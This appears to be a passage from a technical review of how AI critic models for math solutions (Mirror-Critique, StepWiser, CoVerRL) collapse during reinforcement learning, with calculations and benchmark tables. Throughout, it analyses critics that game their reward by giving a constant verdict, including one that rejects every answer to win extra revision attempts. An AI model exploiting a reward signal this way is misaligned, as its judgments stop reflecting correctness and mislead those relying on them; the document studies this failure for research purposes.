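Mirror-Critique's weighted vote uses 16 solutions to each question and 16 critiques of each solution, or 256 critiques per question. Each solution adds w + 0.15 to the total for its answer, where w is the share of its critiques that end in True.

Suppose seven solutions give the same wrong answer and five give the correct one. If the critic's average score is 0.1 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, adding 0.15 to each solution's score gives totals of 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 and 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, so the correct answer wins. A critic that always says False gives every solution a score of 0, so the totals are 1.05 and 0.75 and the wrong answer wins. Without the added 0.15, the two answers would tie at 0. A critic that always says True gives totals of 8.05 and 5.75, so the wrong answer wins again. In both cases, using 256 critiques gives the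 same result as a majority vote.

When the system can abstain, an always-False critic makes it abstain on every question, while an always-True critic never does. A critic that accepted 5% of solutions at random would be nearly as bad as the always-False one, because the winning answer's average score would rarely reach the threshold of 0.20.

Yang, Guo and colleagues measure abstention with an honesty score. They count a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, then report the average as a percentage. A system that always answers therefore scores twice its accuracy, minus 100. The table compares their results on five benchmarks with the scores the constant critics would get. Accuracy is measured without abstention, and honesty is measured at the 0.20 threshold wherever there is a critic.

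| Selection method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Honesty, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Honesty, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution, no critic | 49.2 | −1.6 | 57.3 | 14.6 |
| Always-False critic (calculated) | 55.7 | 0 | 61.8 | 0 |
| Always-True critic (calculated) | 55.7 | 11.4 | 61.8 | 23.6 |
| Critic after imitation only | 55.5 | 20.5 | 62.2 | 30.2 |
| Critic after balanced reward training | 58.2 | 32.7 | 63.0 | 31.3 |

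The balanced critic beat a majority vote by 2.5 points with the smaller models and 1.2 with the larger ones. These gains are modest, and accuracy scores would be a poor way to detect a collapse. An always-False critic would match the majority vote and so score 0.2 points above the smaller critic after imitation. It would also score slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-CFT, a critic trained on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, which scored 55.6 and 61.7 in the same tests.

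The honesty score separates the critics much better, but it also has a flaw. A collapsed critic that refuses every question earns 0, which is higher than the score for answering with a single solution from the smaller solver. On the hardest benchmarks, 0 is also higher than the balanced critic's score. On AIME 2024, the balanced critic scored −13.3 with the smaller models and −26.7 with the larger. On Minerva, another set of math problems, it scored −5.15 and −14.3.

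The same figures allow a rough check that the balanced critic isn't one-sided. If the smaller system always answered, its accuracy of 58.2% would give an honesty score of 16.4. Abstaining raised this to 32.7. Withholding a wrong answer adds a point and withholding a right one subtracts a point, so the system withheld more wrong answers than right ones, by 16.3% of all questions. Since 41.8% of the winning answers were wrong, it must have withheld at least 39% of the wrong answers. It must also have kept at least 56% of the right ones, whereas a critic that always gave the same verdict would have withheld every answer or none.

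The evidence for the larger critic is much weaker. Abstention added only 5.3 points to its honesty, which means it withheld at least 14% of the wrong answers. The version trained by imitation alone gained slightly more from abstaining, 5.8 points, so at the 0.20 threshold, reward training improved the choice of answers but not the decision to abstain. Yang, Guo and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that reward training gave higher honesty at equal accuracy, so 0.20 may just be a poor threshold for the larger critic.

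These bounds concern winning answers, each judged by many critiques, and can't replace recall on individual solutions. That recall would be easy enough to measure, since Hugging Face hosts the weights of the larger balanced critic, though without documentation.

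## StepWiser: mostly correct steps and a critic that accepts

Mirror-Critique's labels were mostly "incorrect", and its critic drifted toward rejection. StepWiser, the critic described in *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), drifted toward acceptance. It judges a solution one step at a time. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict of Positive or Negative. The team trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions with GRPO, rewarding verdicts that match the step's label.

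### Step labels from sampled completions

Checking the final answer gives a label for a whole solution but not for its individual steps. To label a step, Xiong and colleagues have the solver finish the solution 16 times from that point. The share of completions that reach the reference answer estimates the chance of success after the step, which they call the step's Q-value. Labeling the steps of 40,000 problems with the 7-billion-parameter solver took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, even though the team had taught the solver to write fewer, more self-contained steps (about seven per solution instead of ten).

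A rule then turns the estimates into labels:

- The absolute rule (Abs-Q) labels a step correct if at least one of the 16 completions succeeds, and incorrect if all of them fail.
- The ratio rule (Rel-Ratio) divides the success rate after the step by the success rate before it, and labels the step correct if the result is above a threshold. The team chose 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

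A third rule, Rel-Effective, adds a term to the absolute estimate for how much the step changed the chance of success. Suppose 12 of 16 completions succeed before a step and only 4 succeed after it. The absolute rule labels the step correct, while the ratio rule labels it incorrect, because 4/12 is about 0.33. A small drop in the success rate, such as from 60% to 55% (a ratio of 0.92), passes both rules.

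With the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the absolute rule labeled 70.2% of steps correct, mainly because a step needs only one successful completion, even a lucky one, to get that label. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on GRPO training, gives the chance that all K attempts fail as (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts, a step that leaves the solver only a 10% chance of success is still labeled correct 81% of the time, and a step that leaves it a 20% chance is labeled correct 97% of the time. The team had also dropped every problem that the solver failed in all 16 original attempts, so most solutions start from a point where some completions succeed.

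Step labels lean toward "correct" even when people write them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset that Critic-CoT also used, are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are fully correct. One wrong step makes a solution incorrect, even if every step before it is right. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, a six-step solution would be free of errors only 15% of the time. Training on the same solutions can therefore push a critic toward rejection if it judges whole solutions and toward acceptance if it judges steps.

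Some of these "correct" labels are wrong. *SCAN* (2025) points out that sampled completions measure how well the completing model can recover from a step, not whether the step is right. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) studies critics that also take images as input. It finds that steps labeled correct after very few successful completions act like incorrect steps mislabeled as correct, since those successes often come from a later self-correction.

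The ratio rule has a different weakness because it compares two noisy estimates. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true chance of success at 50%, and the solver writes 16 fresh completions before the step and 16 after it. The measured ratio will be 0.8 or lower about 28% of the time, and the rule will then label the step incorrect. This noise may partly explain why the ratio rule's labels are closer to an even split, with 56.5% correct for the smaller model.

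### The ablation without balancing

In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues saw that imbalanced step labels could make the critic degenerate, since it could score well by predicting "correct" in most cases. They discard items with the more common label until both labels are equally frequent. This removes about 40% of the data when 70.2% of the labels are "correct", and 13% when 56.5% are.

To measure the effect, they trained the 7-billion-parameter critic again without this step and tested it on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step in an incorrect solution and accept every step of a correct one. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on the two kinds of solution. These are the results for the ratio rule, first with balancing and then without:

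| Test set | Score | First error found (%) | Correct solution accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 72.6 → 58.8 | 66.5 → 42.5 | 80.0 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 67.2 → 54.8 | 62.6 → 41.6 | 72.6 → 80.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.3 → 41.0 | 57.2 → 29.8 | 48.2 → 65.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 49.8 → 36.9 | 49.4 → 29.4 | 50.2 → 49.6 |
| Average | 60.5 → 47.9 | 58.9 → 35.8 | 62.8 → 72.8 |

The unbalanced critic found far fewer errors and, on three of the four sets, accepted more correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues say that it came to classify most steps as correct, and that reward-driven training strengthened this bias until training became unstable and the model collapsed. They don't publish a training curve, so it's unclear how many updates this took.

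In the tests, the critic leaned strongly toward accepting steps, but it didn't accept all of them. It found more than a third of the errors on average and rejected at least one step in half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

The critic's treatment of wrong steps also changed more than the accuracies show. Suppose a GSM8K solution has six steps, an incorrect solution goes wrong at step three, and the critic judges each step independently. An increase in its acceptance rate for correct steps from about 96% to 99% would then be enough to raise its accuracy on correct solutions from 80.0% to 95.5%. To find the first error in an incorrect solution, the critic must accept two correct steps and reject the third, so its recall on wrong steps would have fallen from about 72% to 43%.

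The other two labeling rules gave similar results. Without balancing, the average score fell from 53.8 to 40.0 under the absolute rule and from 61.9 to 49.4 under Rel-Effective. In both cases, the critic found fewer errors and accepted more correct solutions. Under the absolute rule, the drop removed essentially all the benefit of training with a reward, since a plain classifier that learned the same kind of labels by imitation and wrote no analysis scored 38.9 or 40.9 (the paper prints both).

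### How so small a skew could do so much

Xiong and colleagues' example of unbalanced data has 56.5% correct steps, which is close to an even split. A critic that always answered "correct" on this data would earn an average reward of 0.565, only 0.065 more than on balanced data. The imbalance was larger for Mirror-Critique's critic, which had three incorrect solutions for each correct one.

The actual skew in the ablation may have been larger. The paper's appendix gives the 56.5% figure for the 1.5-billion-parameter solver with a threshold of 0.8, but the ablation used the 7-billion-parameter solver with a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold can only turn "incorrect" labels into "correct" ones. The larger solver also produces different steps and completions, which could change the ratio. The paper doesn't give the ratio for the ablation run.

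Even a true 56.5% could matter, though, if the critic is weak. The fixed-skill model used above for Mirror-Critique gives these end points at 56.5% correct labels:

| Accuracy on each kind of step at the start | Correct steps accepted at the end | Incorrect steps rejected at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 85% | 20% |
| 60% | 75% | 43% |
| 70% | 76% | 63% |
| 80% | 83% | 76% |

A critic that starts below about 53% ends up accepting everything, while one that starts at 80% barely changes. When 70.2% of steps are labeled correct, the cutoff for complete collapse rises to about 61%.

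In this model, a critic's accuracy is its agreement with the training labels, so noisy labels keep it low however good the critic is. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared labels from the "at least one success" rule with human labels on part of PRM800K. Across seven models used to write the completions, the two sets agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A critic that judged every step as the human annotators did would earn about that share of the reward. On StepWiser's absolute-rule data, answering "correct" every time would earn 70.2%. The comparison is loose because the steps come from different datasets, but it suggests that a constant verdict could earn more than judging steps correctly under this rule. I think this is the most plausible reason that a modest skew did so much harm, though nobody has measured agreement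 with human labels for the ratio rule.

The starting model may also have leaned toward acceptance before it saw any step labels, as SCRIT's 72-billion-parameter model did. Research on ordinary classifiers suggests that imbalance has its greatest effect early in training. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites work in which the more common class dominates the first updates, so accuracy on the rarer class drops before it recovers. A critic trained with GRPO may stop getting useful updates before it can recover in this way.

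The amount of data is a less likely explanation. Down-sampling leaves fewer labeled steps, but 800 updates of 1,024 steps each use about 819,000, and the smaller model's data had about 3.5 million. The balanced critic probably saw few steps more than once.

Some of the acceptance bias in step critics may come from wrong labels, which balancing can't correct. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on labels from the "at least one success" rule. It found the first error in 20% of incorrect ProcessBench solutions and accepted 71% of correct ones, averaged over the same four sets. They then used another model to identify completions that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and counted them as failures. The retrained classifier found 35% of first errors and still accepted 72% of correct solutions. StepWiser's balancing under the absolute rule raised the share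 of first errors found by more, from 28% to 55%, but lowered the share of correct solutions accepted from 69% to 53%. Correcting labels may therefore make a critic better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, and balancing may mostly reduce its bias toward accepting. The two effects are hard to separate even here, because the correction only changes labels from "correct" to "incorrect" and so also changes the label ratio.

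The ablation shows that leaving out the balancing step harmed this critic under three labeling rules. It doesn't show how the harm grows with the skew, because each rule has only one balanced and one unbalanced run, and the rules differ in label quality as well as label ratio. The critic lost 13.8 points under the absolute rule, which had the more skewed labels, and 12.6 under the ratio rule, but that difference is too small to conclude much from. A better test would keep the labeling rule fixed and vary the share of correct labels on both sides of 50%, for example from 30% to 70%, with several runs at each setting.

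### When all four verdicts agree

StepWiser's training had another problem that could make a bias permanent. In initial experiments, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly, especially at 7 billion parameters. The trainer samples four critiques of each step, and soon all four tended to end in the same verdict. Since unanimous groups add nothing to a GRPO update, performance stalled after about 200 of the 800 updates in a full run.

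Groups of four are unanimous more often than the groups of 8 and 16 used to train the other critics. If the critic accepts a step with probability 0.5, 12.5% of groups are unanimous, rising to 81% at 0.95 and 96% at 0.99. In a batch of 1,024 steps, that leaves about 190 useful groups at 0.95 and about 40 at 0.99.

A stall doesn't prove that a critic is one-sided. A good critic that confidently accepts correct steps and rejects incorrect ones also produces unanimous groups, and it has little left to learn from them. The two cases differ in their rewards. For a good critic, nearly every unanimous group gets a reward of 1. For a critic that accepts everything, when 56.5% of steps are labeled correct, 43.5% of the groups get 0, all of them on incorrect steps. A developer could log the rewards and step labels of unanimous groups during training with almost no overhead.

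If skewed labels first push the critic toward acceptance and its verdicts then become uniform, the bias is hard to undo. Suppose a developer notices the problem when the critic accepts every step with probability 0.99, and switches to balanced data. Half of the next batch, 512 items, are incorrect steps. For about 492 of these, all four of the critic's verdicts are wrong, so they don't affect the update. Only about 20 get a correct rejection that the trainer can reward.

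GRPO does give such rare successes extra weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single correct output in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct output in an evenly split group. In a group of four, a lone rejection gets 1.73 if the step is incorrect and −1.73 if it is correct. On balanced data, these cancel for a critic that can't tell correct steps from incorrect ones, so the extra weight doesn't help it recover.

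Xiong and colleagues adopted clip-higher, a technique from *DAPO*, to keep the verdicts varied. GRPO limits how far training on one batch can change the probability of a token, a unit of text that the model writes. In the usual setting, the update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach only about 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain while rare ones gain slowly. Clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A rare token that gained as much as the limit allowed from every batch would then go from 1% to 10% in about ten batches instead of 13.

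With clip-higher, the 7-billion-parameter critic explored more and reached a higher training reward. The technique can slow the loss of variety, but it provides no training signal from a group that is already unanimous, and it treats both verdicts the same way. It also seems not to have prevented the acceptance bias, because the team says the unbalanced critics used its full training pipeline except for balancing, which presumably included clip-higher.

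Other methods also deal with unanimous groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, which predicts which items will be uninformative and skips them to save computation. This could hurt a one-sided critic, because the skipped items would include those with the rarer label, which the critic always gets wrong. Another method, RL-ZVP, builds a training signal from the entropy of individual tokens even when all the rewards are equal, so a unanimously wrong group would still produce an update.

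### The same score without written reasoning

Xiong and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on balanced data to give its verdict without a written analysis, with a penalty of −1 for breaking the format. It stopped writing an analysis within 20 updates. It averaged 47.9 on ProcessBench, the same as the critic trained on unbalanced data that did write an analysis.

| Critic (ratio rule, 7B) | First error found (%) | Correct solution accepted (%) | Plain average | ProcessBench score |
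| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced, with analysis | 58.9 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Unbalanced, with analysis | 35.8 | 72.8 | 54.3 | 47.9 |
| Balanced, without analysis | 39.8 | 61.8 | 50.8 | 47.9 |

The team attributes the lower score without analysis to the critic becoming worse overall at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, with accuracy falling on both correct and incorrect solutions. The separate figures only partly support this. Accuracy on correct solutions hardly changed, and on GSM8K it rose slightly, from 80.0% to 82.5%. Nearly all of the loss was in finding errors, as it was for the unbalanced critic. But the unbalanced critic's acceptance rate for correct solutions also rose by 10 percentage points, as one would expect from a shift toward acceptance.

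Removing the analysis seems to have reduced skill more, since the plain average fell by about 10 points, against 6.5 for the unbalanced critic. But the harmonic mean also penalizes a gap between the two accuracies, and the unbalanced critic had a larger gap, so both critics ended up with the same score. Removing the analysis mattered much less for the smaller critic, whose ProcessBench score fell only from 36.2 to 34.3.

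### What an accepting critic costs a search

Xiong and colleagues use StepWiser to supervise a solver as it writes. The critic accepts each step or makes the solver retry it, up to five times. With the balanced ratio-rule critic, average accuracy on two test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger solver and from 31.2% to 36.9% for the smaller. A critic that accepted every step would never trigger a retry, so accuracy would not improve. The team didn't run this search with the unbalanced critics, but those critics would presumably have kept part of the gain.

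Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances do more lasting damage than wrong rejections when a critic picks one of many finished solutions. If a share p of the solutions are correct and the critic accepts all of those plus a share α of the incorrect ones, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α), the precision of its acceptances, as the number of candidates grows. When a quarter of the solutions are correct, a critic that accepts 30% of the incorrect ones can't get above 53%, and one that accepts 70% of them can't get above 32%. A critic that never accepts an incorrect solution has no such limit, even if it wrongly rejects many correct ones. As long as it accepts some correct solutions, it will eventually find one given enough candidates.

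## CoVerRL: a critic trained on majority-vote labels that rejects every solution

*CoVerRL* trains a critic without the reference answers that Mirror-Critique and StepWiser used for their labels. The model answers each problem many times, and its most frequent answer becomes a provisional label. The same model is both solver and critic, so a failure in the critic can damage the solver too. This happened in one of the paper's baselines, where a 3-billion-parameter model came to reject every solution and then lost almost all of its problem-solving ability.

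### Labels from a vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the voting method in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The solver writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the trainer uses 32 of them. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on the AIME 2024 problems raised its score on those same problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

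The rewards can be mostly right even when the labels are mostly wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most frequent answer, used as the label, was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most differed from the wrong label too, so they correctly received 0. On average, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's outputs.

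That scatter helps a solver but could harm a critic. If a critic judged all those outputs and the labels came from the vote, 83.4% of the labels would be "incorrect", and the critic could earn 83.4% of the reward by rejecting everything.

Voting also has a weakness that appears later in training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so becomes more popular. When the CoVerRL team ran TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed around 70%. More votes don't solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the error from drawing too few samples and the error that remains when the model's most likely answer is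 wrong. They say the second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

CoVerRL uses a critic to look for these popular errors. The critic learns from the same votes, so it can catch a popular error only if what it learns about bad reasoning on other problems also applies to the problem at hand.

### The baseline that collapsed

The failed baseline combines TTRL's labels with the training method from *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). In PAG, a model writes a solution, checks it, and writes a second solution only if it judged the first one wrong. PAG trains both roles with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

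PAG works well when its rewards are based on reference answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic accepted 91.2% of its own correct solutions to MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and rejected 65.8% of its incorrect ones. A 7-billion-parameter critic accepted 94.2% and rejected 76.4%, respectively. PAG doesn't balance the labels, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 62% of first attempts right on MATH500, so its labels probably weren't far from an even split.

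CoVerRL trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH training problems using a version of PAG that replaced the reference answers with majority-vote labels and kept the other main components. The critic's recall on correct solutions dropped to near zero, while its recall on incorrect ones rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. First-attempt accuracy then also collapsed and stayed extremely low.

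Jiang and colleagues saw the same always-reject collapse with true labels when they changed a different part of PAG. Normally, each verdict earns only its own reward. When they also credited the verdict with rewards from later turns, the critic began to call every answer wrong, because a rejection gives the model a second attempt and another chance at a reward.

Suppose 60% of first attempts are correct, and a revision keeps 90% of right answers and repairs 10% of wrong ones. Without PAG's bonus for improved answers, accepting everything earns 0.6 per problem. Rejecting everything earns 0.98, with 0.4 from the verdicts and 0.58 from the revised answers. The critic therefore has a strong incentive to reject even though most solutions are correct. The TTRL baseline kept PAG's separation of turns, so this leak probably didn't cause its collapse.

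### From wrong verdicts to lost answers

With an always-reject critic, the model must revise every solution. The revision prompt contains a statement that the model judged its previous answer wrong and an instruction to reflect and answer again. A model that follows this prompt will tend to change its answer, and changing a correct answer makes it wrong.

The untrained Llama model already lost a little accuracy this way. On MATH500, it got 42.7% right on the first attempt and 41.0% after revising the solutions it had rejected. With an always-reject critic, the model revises every right answer and may make it wrong. For example, if 45% of first attempts are right, and revision keeps 30% of the right answers and repairs 5% of the wrong ones, final accuracy is about 16%.

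If the model had ignored its first attempt and started again, it would still have been right about 43% of the time, so careless revision alone doesn't explain the fall to nearly zero. The model must have either abandoned almost every right answer and corrected almost none of the wrong ones, or stopped giving answers that the checker could read. The paper doesn't show which of these happened.

Forced revision doesn't always lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always wrote a second attempt, with rewards based on reference answers. It scored 62.1% on the first attempt and 64.0% on the second. It soon learned to repeat its first answer most of the time.

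The Llama baseline had no reference answers to correct the damage. *CoVerRL* reports that the collapse spread from final answers to first attempts but does not explain how. It may have spread through the shared weights, since each update to the critic or the reviser also changes the solver. Once the solver's first attempts get worse, the most frequent answer is wrong more often, and the trainer rewards that wrong answer. If the attempts also become more scattered, fewer of them match the most frequent answer, so a larger share of the critic's labels are "incorrect", which pushes it further toward rejecting.

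### Too many incorrect labels, or too much variety among them

According to CoVerRL, the critic collapses because solutions that reach the majority answer tend to share similar reasoning, while the others go wrong in many different ways. Without balanced sampling, the paper argues, the model overfits to the features of the incorrect solutions and can no longer recognize correct ones.

A simpler explanation is that more labels were "incorrect" than "correct". This can happen because the most frequent answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. If 12 of 32 attempts share an answer and the other 20 are spread over nine other answers, 62.5% of the labels are "incorrect". The paper doesn't give the shares for the Llama baseline, but the solver's accuracy limits how unbalanced they could have been. On any problem, the most frequent answer has at least as many votes as the correct one, so a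 solver that is right 42.7% of the time gives the most frequent answer at least 42.7% of the time on average. At most about 57% of the labels could therefore be "incorrect".

This estimate uses MATH500, but the baseline trained on other MATH problems and may have sampled more varied answers, so the true share could have been somewhat higher. It was still probably much closer to 50% than Mirror-Critique's 75% was. The share should also have shrunk during training, because TTRL rewards agreement with the majority. With TTRL alone, the same Llama model reached 52.6% on MATH500, and at that accuracy at least half of its answers to similar problems would be labeled "correct".

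A mild early skew could still have caused the collapse if the critic was weak. In the fixed-skill model used above for Mirror-Critique and StepWiser, when 57% of labels are "incorrect", a critic that starts with less than about 54% accuracy on both correct and incorrect solutions ends up rejecting everything. One that starts at 57% settles at accepting 31% of correct solutions and rejecting 80% of incorrect ones. The untrained Llama critic had an overall accuracy of 57.0% on MATH500, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. So the skew alone could explain a strong lean toward rejection, but it explains a complete collapse only if the critic was slightly weaker than its accuracy suggests, or if it collapsed before the skew shrank.

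One problem with the variety explanation is that correct solutions should be easier to recognize, not harder, if they resemble each other. The best defense of the explanation is that the critic learns little more from 12 nearly identical correct solutions than from one, while it learns something new from each of 20 different wrong ones, so the imbalance in distinct examples is larger than the raw counts suggest. But the reward for always giving the same verdict depends only on the counts. The team didn't measure how varied the correct and wrong solutions were, or change the variety while holding the counts fixed.

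### Equal numbers of verdicts for the most and least popular answers

CoVerRL samples 32 solutions to each problem and takes the most frequent answer as the provisional label. The critic judges up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. The trainer keeps the problem in the training data if the critic accepts more than half of them and drops it otherwise.

For each remaining problem, the trainer picks a solution with the least frequent answer and has the critic judge it eight times, as many times as it judged majority-answer solutions. The target verdict is "incorrect" for the least frequent answer and "correct" for the majority answer. Whenever the critic rejects a solution, the model writes six revisions, each of which earns a reward if its answer matches the majority answer.

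Only the numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts are equal. The eight "correct" targets can belong to eight different solutions, while all eight "incorrect" targets belong to one. CoVerRL therefore removes the difference in numbers but also reverses the difference in variety within each problem, so we can't tell from its success which difference caused the collapse.

One of the paper's ablations comes closer by having the critic judge a single randomly chosen majority-answer solution per problem, which removed the variety from the "correct" side. Accuracy on MATH500 after revision fell only from 71.9% to 71.1%. This fits the simpler explanation somewhat better, but the "incorrect" side also had one solution per problem, and the test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base instead of the Llama model that had collapsed.

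Choosing the rarest answer seems to matter little. When the team picked a minority answer at random instead, results were about the same on MATH500, slightly better on AMC (a set of competition problems) and slightly worse on two other benchmarks. A rare answer is a fairly reliable example of an error, but it may also be easy to spot. Popular errors are more dangerous because when a wrong answer wins the vote and passes the filter, the critic is rewarded for accepting it.

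If the critic started rejecting everything, no problem would pass the filter, and training would stop for both roles because they would have no data. This would also prevent the collapsed critic from damaging the solver further.

### The argument that balanced pairs act like preferences

CoVerRL argues in its appendix that equal numbers make the critic's training resemble direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The appendix derives GRPO's update, while the simpler argument given earlier for Critic-CoT and SCRIT counted only rewards.

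Let *a* be the probability that the critic accepts a majority-answer solution and *b* the probability that it accepts a rare-answer one. For the majority answer, acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, so the average reward is *a* and the standard deviation is σₐ = √(a(1 − a)). The standard GRPO advantages are then

- √((1 − a)/a) for an acceptance, and
- −√(a/(1 − a)) for a rejection.

The critic accepts with probability *a* and rejects with probability 1 − *a*. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives σₐ and −σₐ, so the expected update raises the log-probability of accepting and lowers that of rejecting, each with weight σₐ. For the rare answer, the update does the reverse, with weight σ_b = √(b(1 − b)).

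The appendix then treats lowering the log-probability of rejection as the same thing as raising the log-probability of acceptance. With equal numbers of verdicts, and with σₐ and σ_b both equal to σ, the total update becomes

2σ(∇log a − ∇log b),

where ∇ stands for the direction in which the model's weights must change to raise a quantity. DPO's update has the same form, a weight multiplied by the difference between a preferred and a rejected item. In DPO, though, the two items are different responses to one prompt. Here the response is always "correct" and the prompts contain different solutions, so the critic learns which of the two solutions deserves that verdict more.

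The derivation assumes that the critic always gives one of the two verdicts and that the groups are large enough for their averages to match the expected values, although they contain at most eight verdicts. The appendix justifies the equal weights by assuming that the critic is about as good at accepting majority answers as at rejecting rare ones, so that *a* is close to 1 − *b*. It also treats the two log-probabilities as opposites, which is exact only when the probability is 0.5. By the appendix's earlier formula, when *a* = 0.9, a small change in the log-probability of accepting changes the log-probability of rejecting by nine times as much in the opposite direction.

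The last assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Raising log *a* and lowering log(1 − *a*) with equal weight is the same as raising their difference, which is the logit of accepting. The exact update is therefore

σₐ∇logit(a) − σ_b∇logit(b).

So the argument holds if logits replace log-probabilities. When the weights are equal, the critic gains only by separating the two logits, as in the simpler version. The weights are also equal when the critic has no skill and *a* equals *b*, so balancing wouldn't move such a critic away from always rejecting, as in the calculation for Mirror-Critique.

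The appendix also describes what happens when the critic is more accurate on one type of answer than the other. If it accepts 95% of majority answers and 50% of rare ones, the weights are 0.22 and 0.50, so training concentrates on the rare answers, where the critic does worse. The appendix calls this automatic focus on harder material an auto-curriculum.

This holds whether or not the labels are correct. When the majority is wrong, the critic learns to prefer a common wrong answer to a rare one that might be correct. The derivation also applies to GRPO, so it doesn't explain why the PPO baseline collapsed.

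### What else changed between the two runs

CoVerRL differs from the TTRL baseline in more than balancing. It also replaces PPO with GRPO, filters out problems whose majority answer the critic rejects, and groups verdicts on different solutions that share an answer. The team credits both balanced sampling and the switch to GRPO.

PPO is unlikely to be the whole cause. Jiang and colleagues used it to train critics on reference-answer labels without a collapse, and Zuo and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gave closely matching results when they trained a solver on majority votes. But nobody compared the two methods on a critic trained on majority-vote labels.

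Another possible factor is clip-higher, the technique StepWiser used to keep verdicts varied. CoVerRL uses it and gets worse results without it. On AMC, removing it lowered accuracy after revision from 38.6% to 31.6%, below the same version's first-attempt accuracy of 33.1%. Yet when the team added clip-higher to plain TTRL, which has no critic, training collapsed, so majority-vote training can fail even without a critic. It is unclear whether the TTRL baseline with PAG used clip-higher. However, the baseline's final accuracy collapsed before its first-attempt accuracy did, which suggests that the problem started with the critic or the revisions.

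No ablation in the paper or its appendix removes the equal-numbers rule alone. The team removed or changed the filter, the critic's updates, the training on revisions, the grouping of verdicts, the choice of the rarest answer and clip-higher. A cleaner test would add balanced sampling to the collapsed baseline while keeping PPO, or run CoVerRL with the verdicts in their natural proportions. Without such a test, the Llama result is good evidence that majority-vote labels can lead to an always-reject critic, but weaker evidence that balancing prevents it.

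### What the balanced critic achieved

The Llama model trained with CoVerRL didn't collapse, and its revisions became useful. These are its results on MATH500, in percent, with the baseline's approximate end point read from the paper's description:

| Training | First attempt | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| TTRL | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| TTRL with PAG | very low | near 0 |
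| CoVerRL | 55.9 | 59.3 |

CoVerRL reports that the Llama model produced an average of 434 verdicts and 1,160 revisions per training step. Each rejection led to six revisions, so the critic rejected roughly 193 solutions per step, or 45% of those it judged, if the counts include all verdicts and revisions. A perfect critic would reject half on balanced data.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CoVerRL reports that the share of incorrect answers the filter removed rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it discarded about 5% of the correct ones. The paper confusingly calls the second figure the false positive rate, though it counts correct answers that the critic wrongly rejected. In this report's terms, recall stayed around 95% on correct answers and ended near 50% on incorrect ones. These rates fit the critic's reported accuracy of 81.2% on MATH500, since a critic with those recalls scores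 81% if 69% of the solutions are correct.

This critic leans toward accepting solutions, unlike the collapsed baseline, which rejects every one. The auto-curriculum should have shifted training toward whichever task the critic did worse, accepting correct solutions or rejecting wrong ones, until it did both equally well. But the critic trained on rare errors, while the filter has to catch errors that won the majority vote, so its accuracy on the two tasks may have been more balanced on its training data than in use.

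The filter still improved the labels. With CoVerRL, the share of correct labels for this model rose from 75% to 88%, compared with about 70% under TTRL. Dropping problems on which the top answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes helped only early on, because a wrong answer with many votes passes that test.

The critics' accuracy on other benchmarks is less reassuring. The table gives it next to the score of the better constant verdict, calculated from each model's first-attempt accuracy:

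| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 81.2 vs. 69.0 | 77.2 vs. 55.9 | 86.5 vs. 76.8 |
| AMC | 64.4 vs. 64.0 | 76.2 vs. 71.7 | 70.9 vs. 52.4 |
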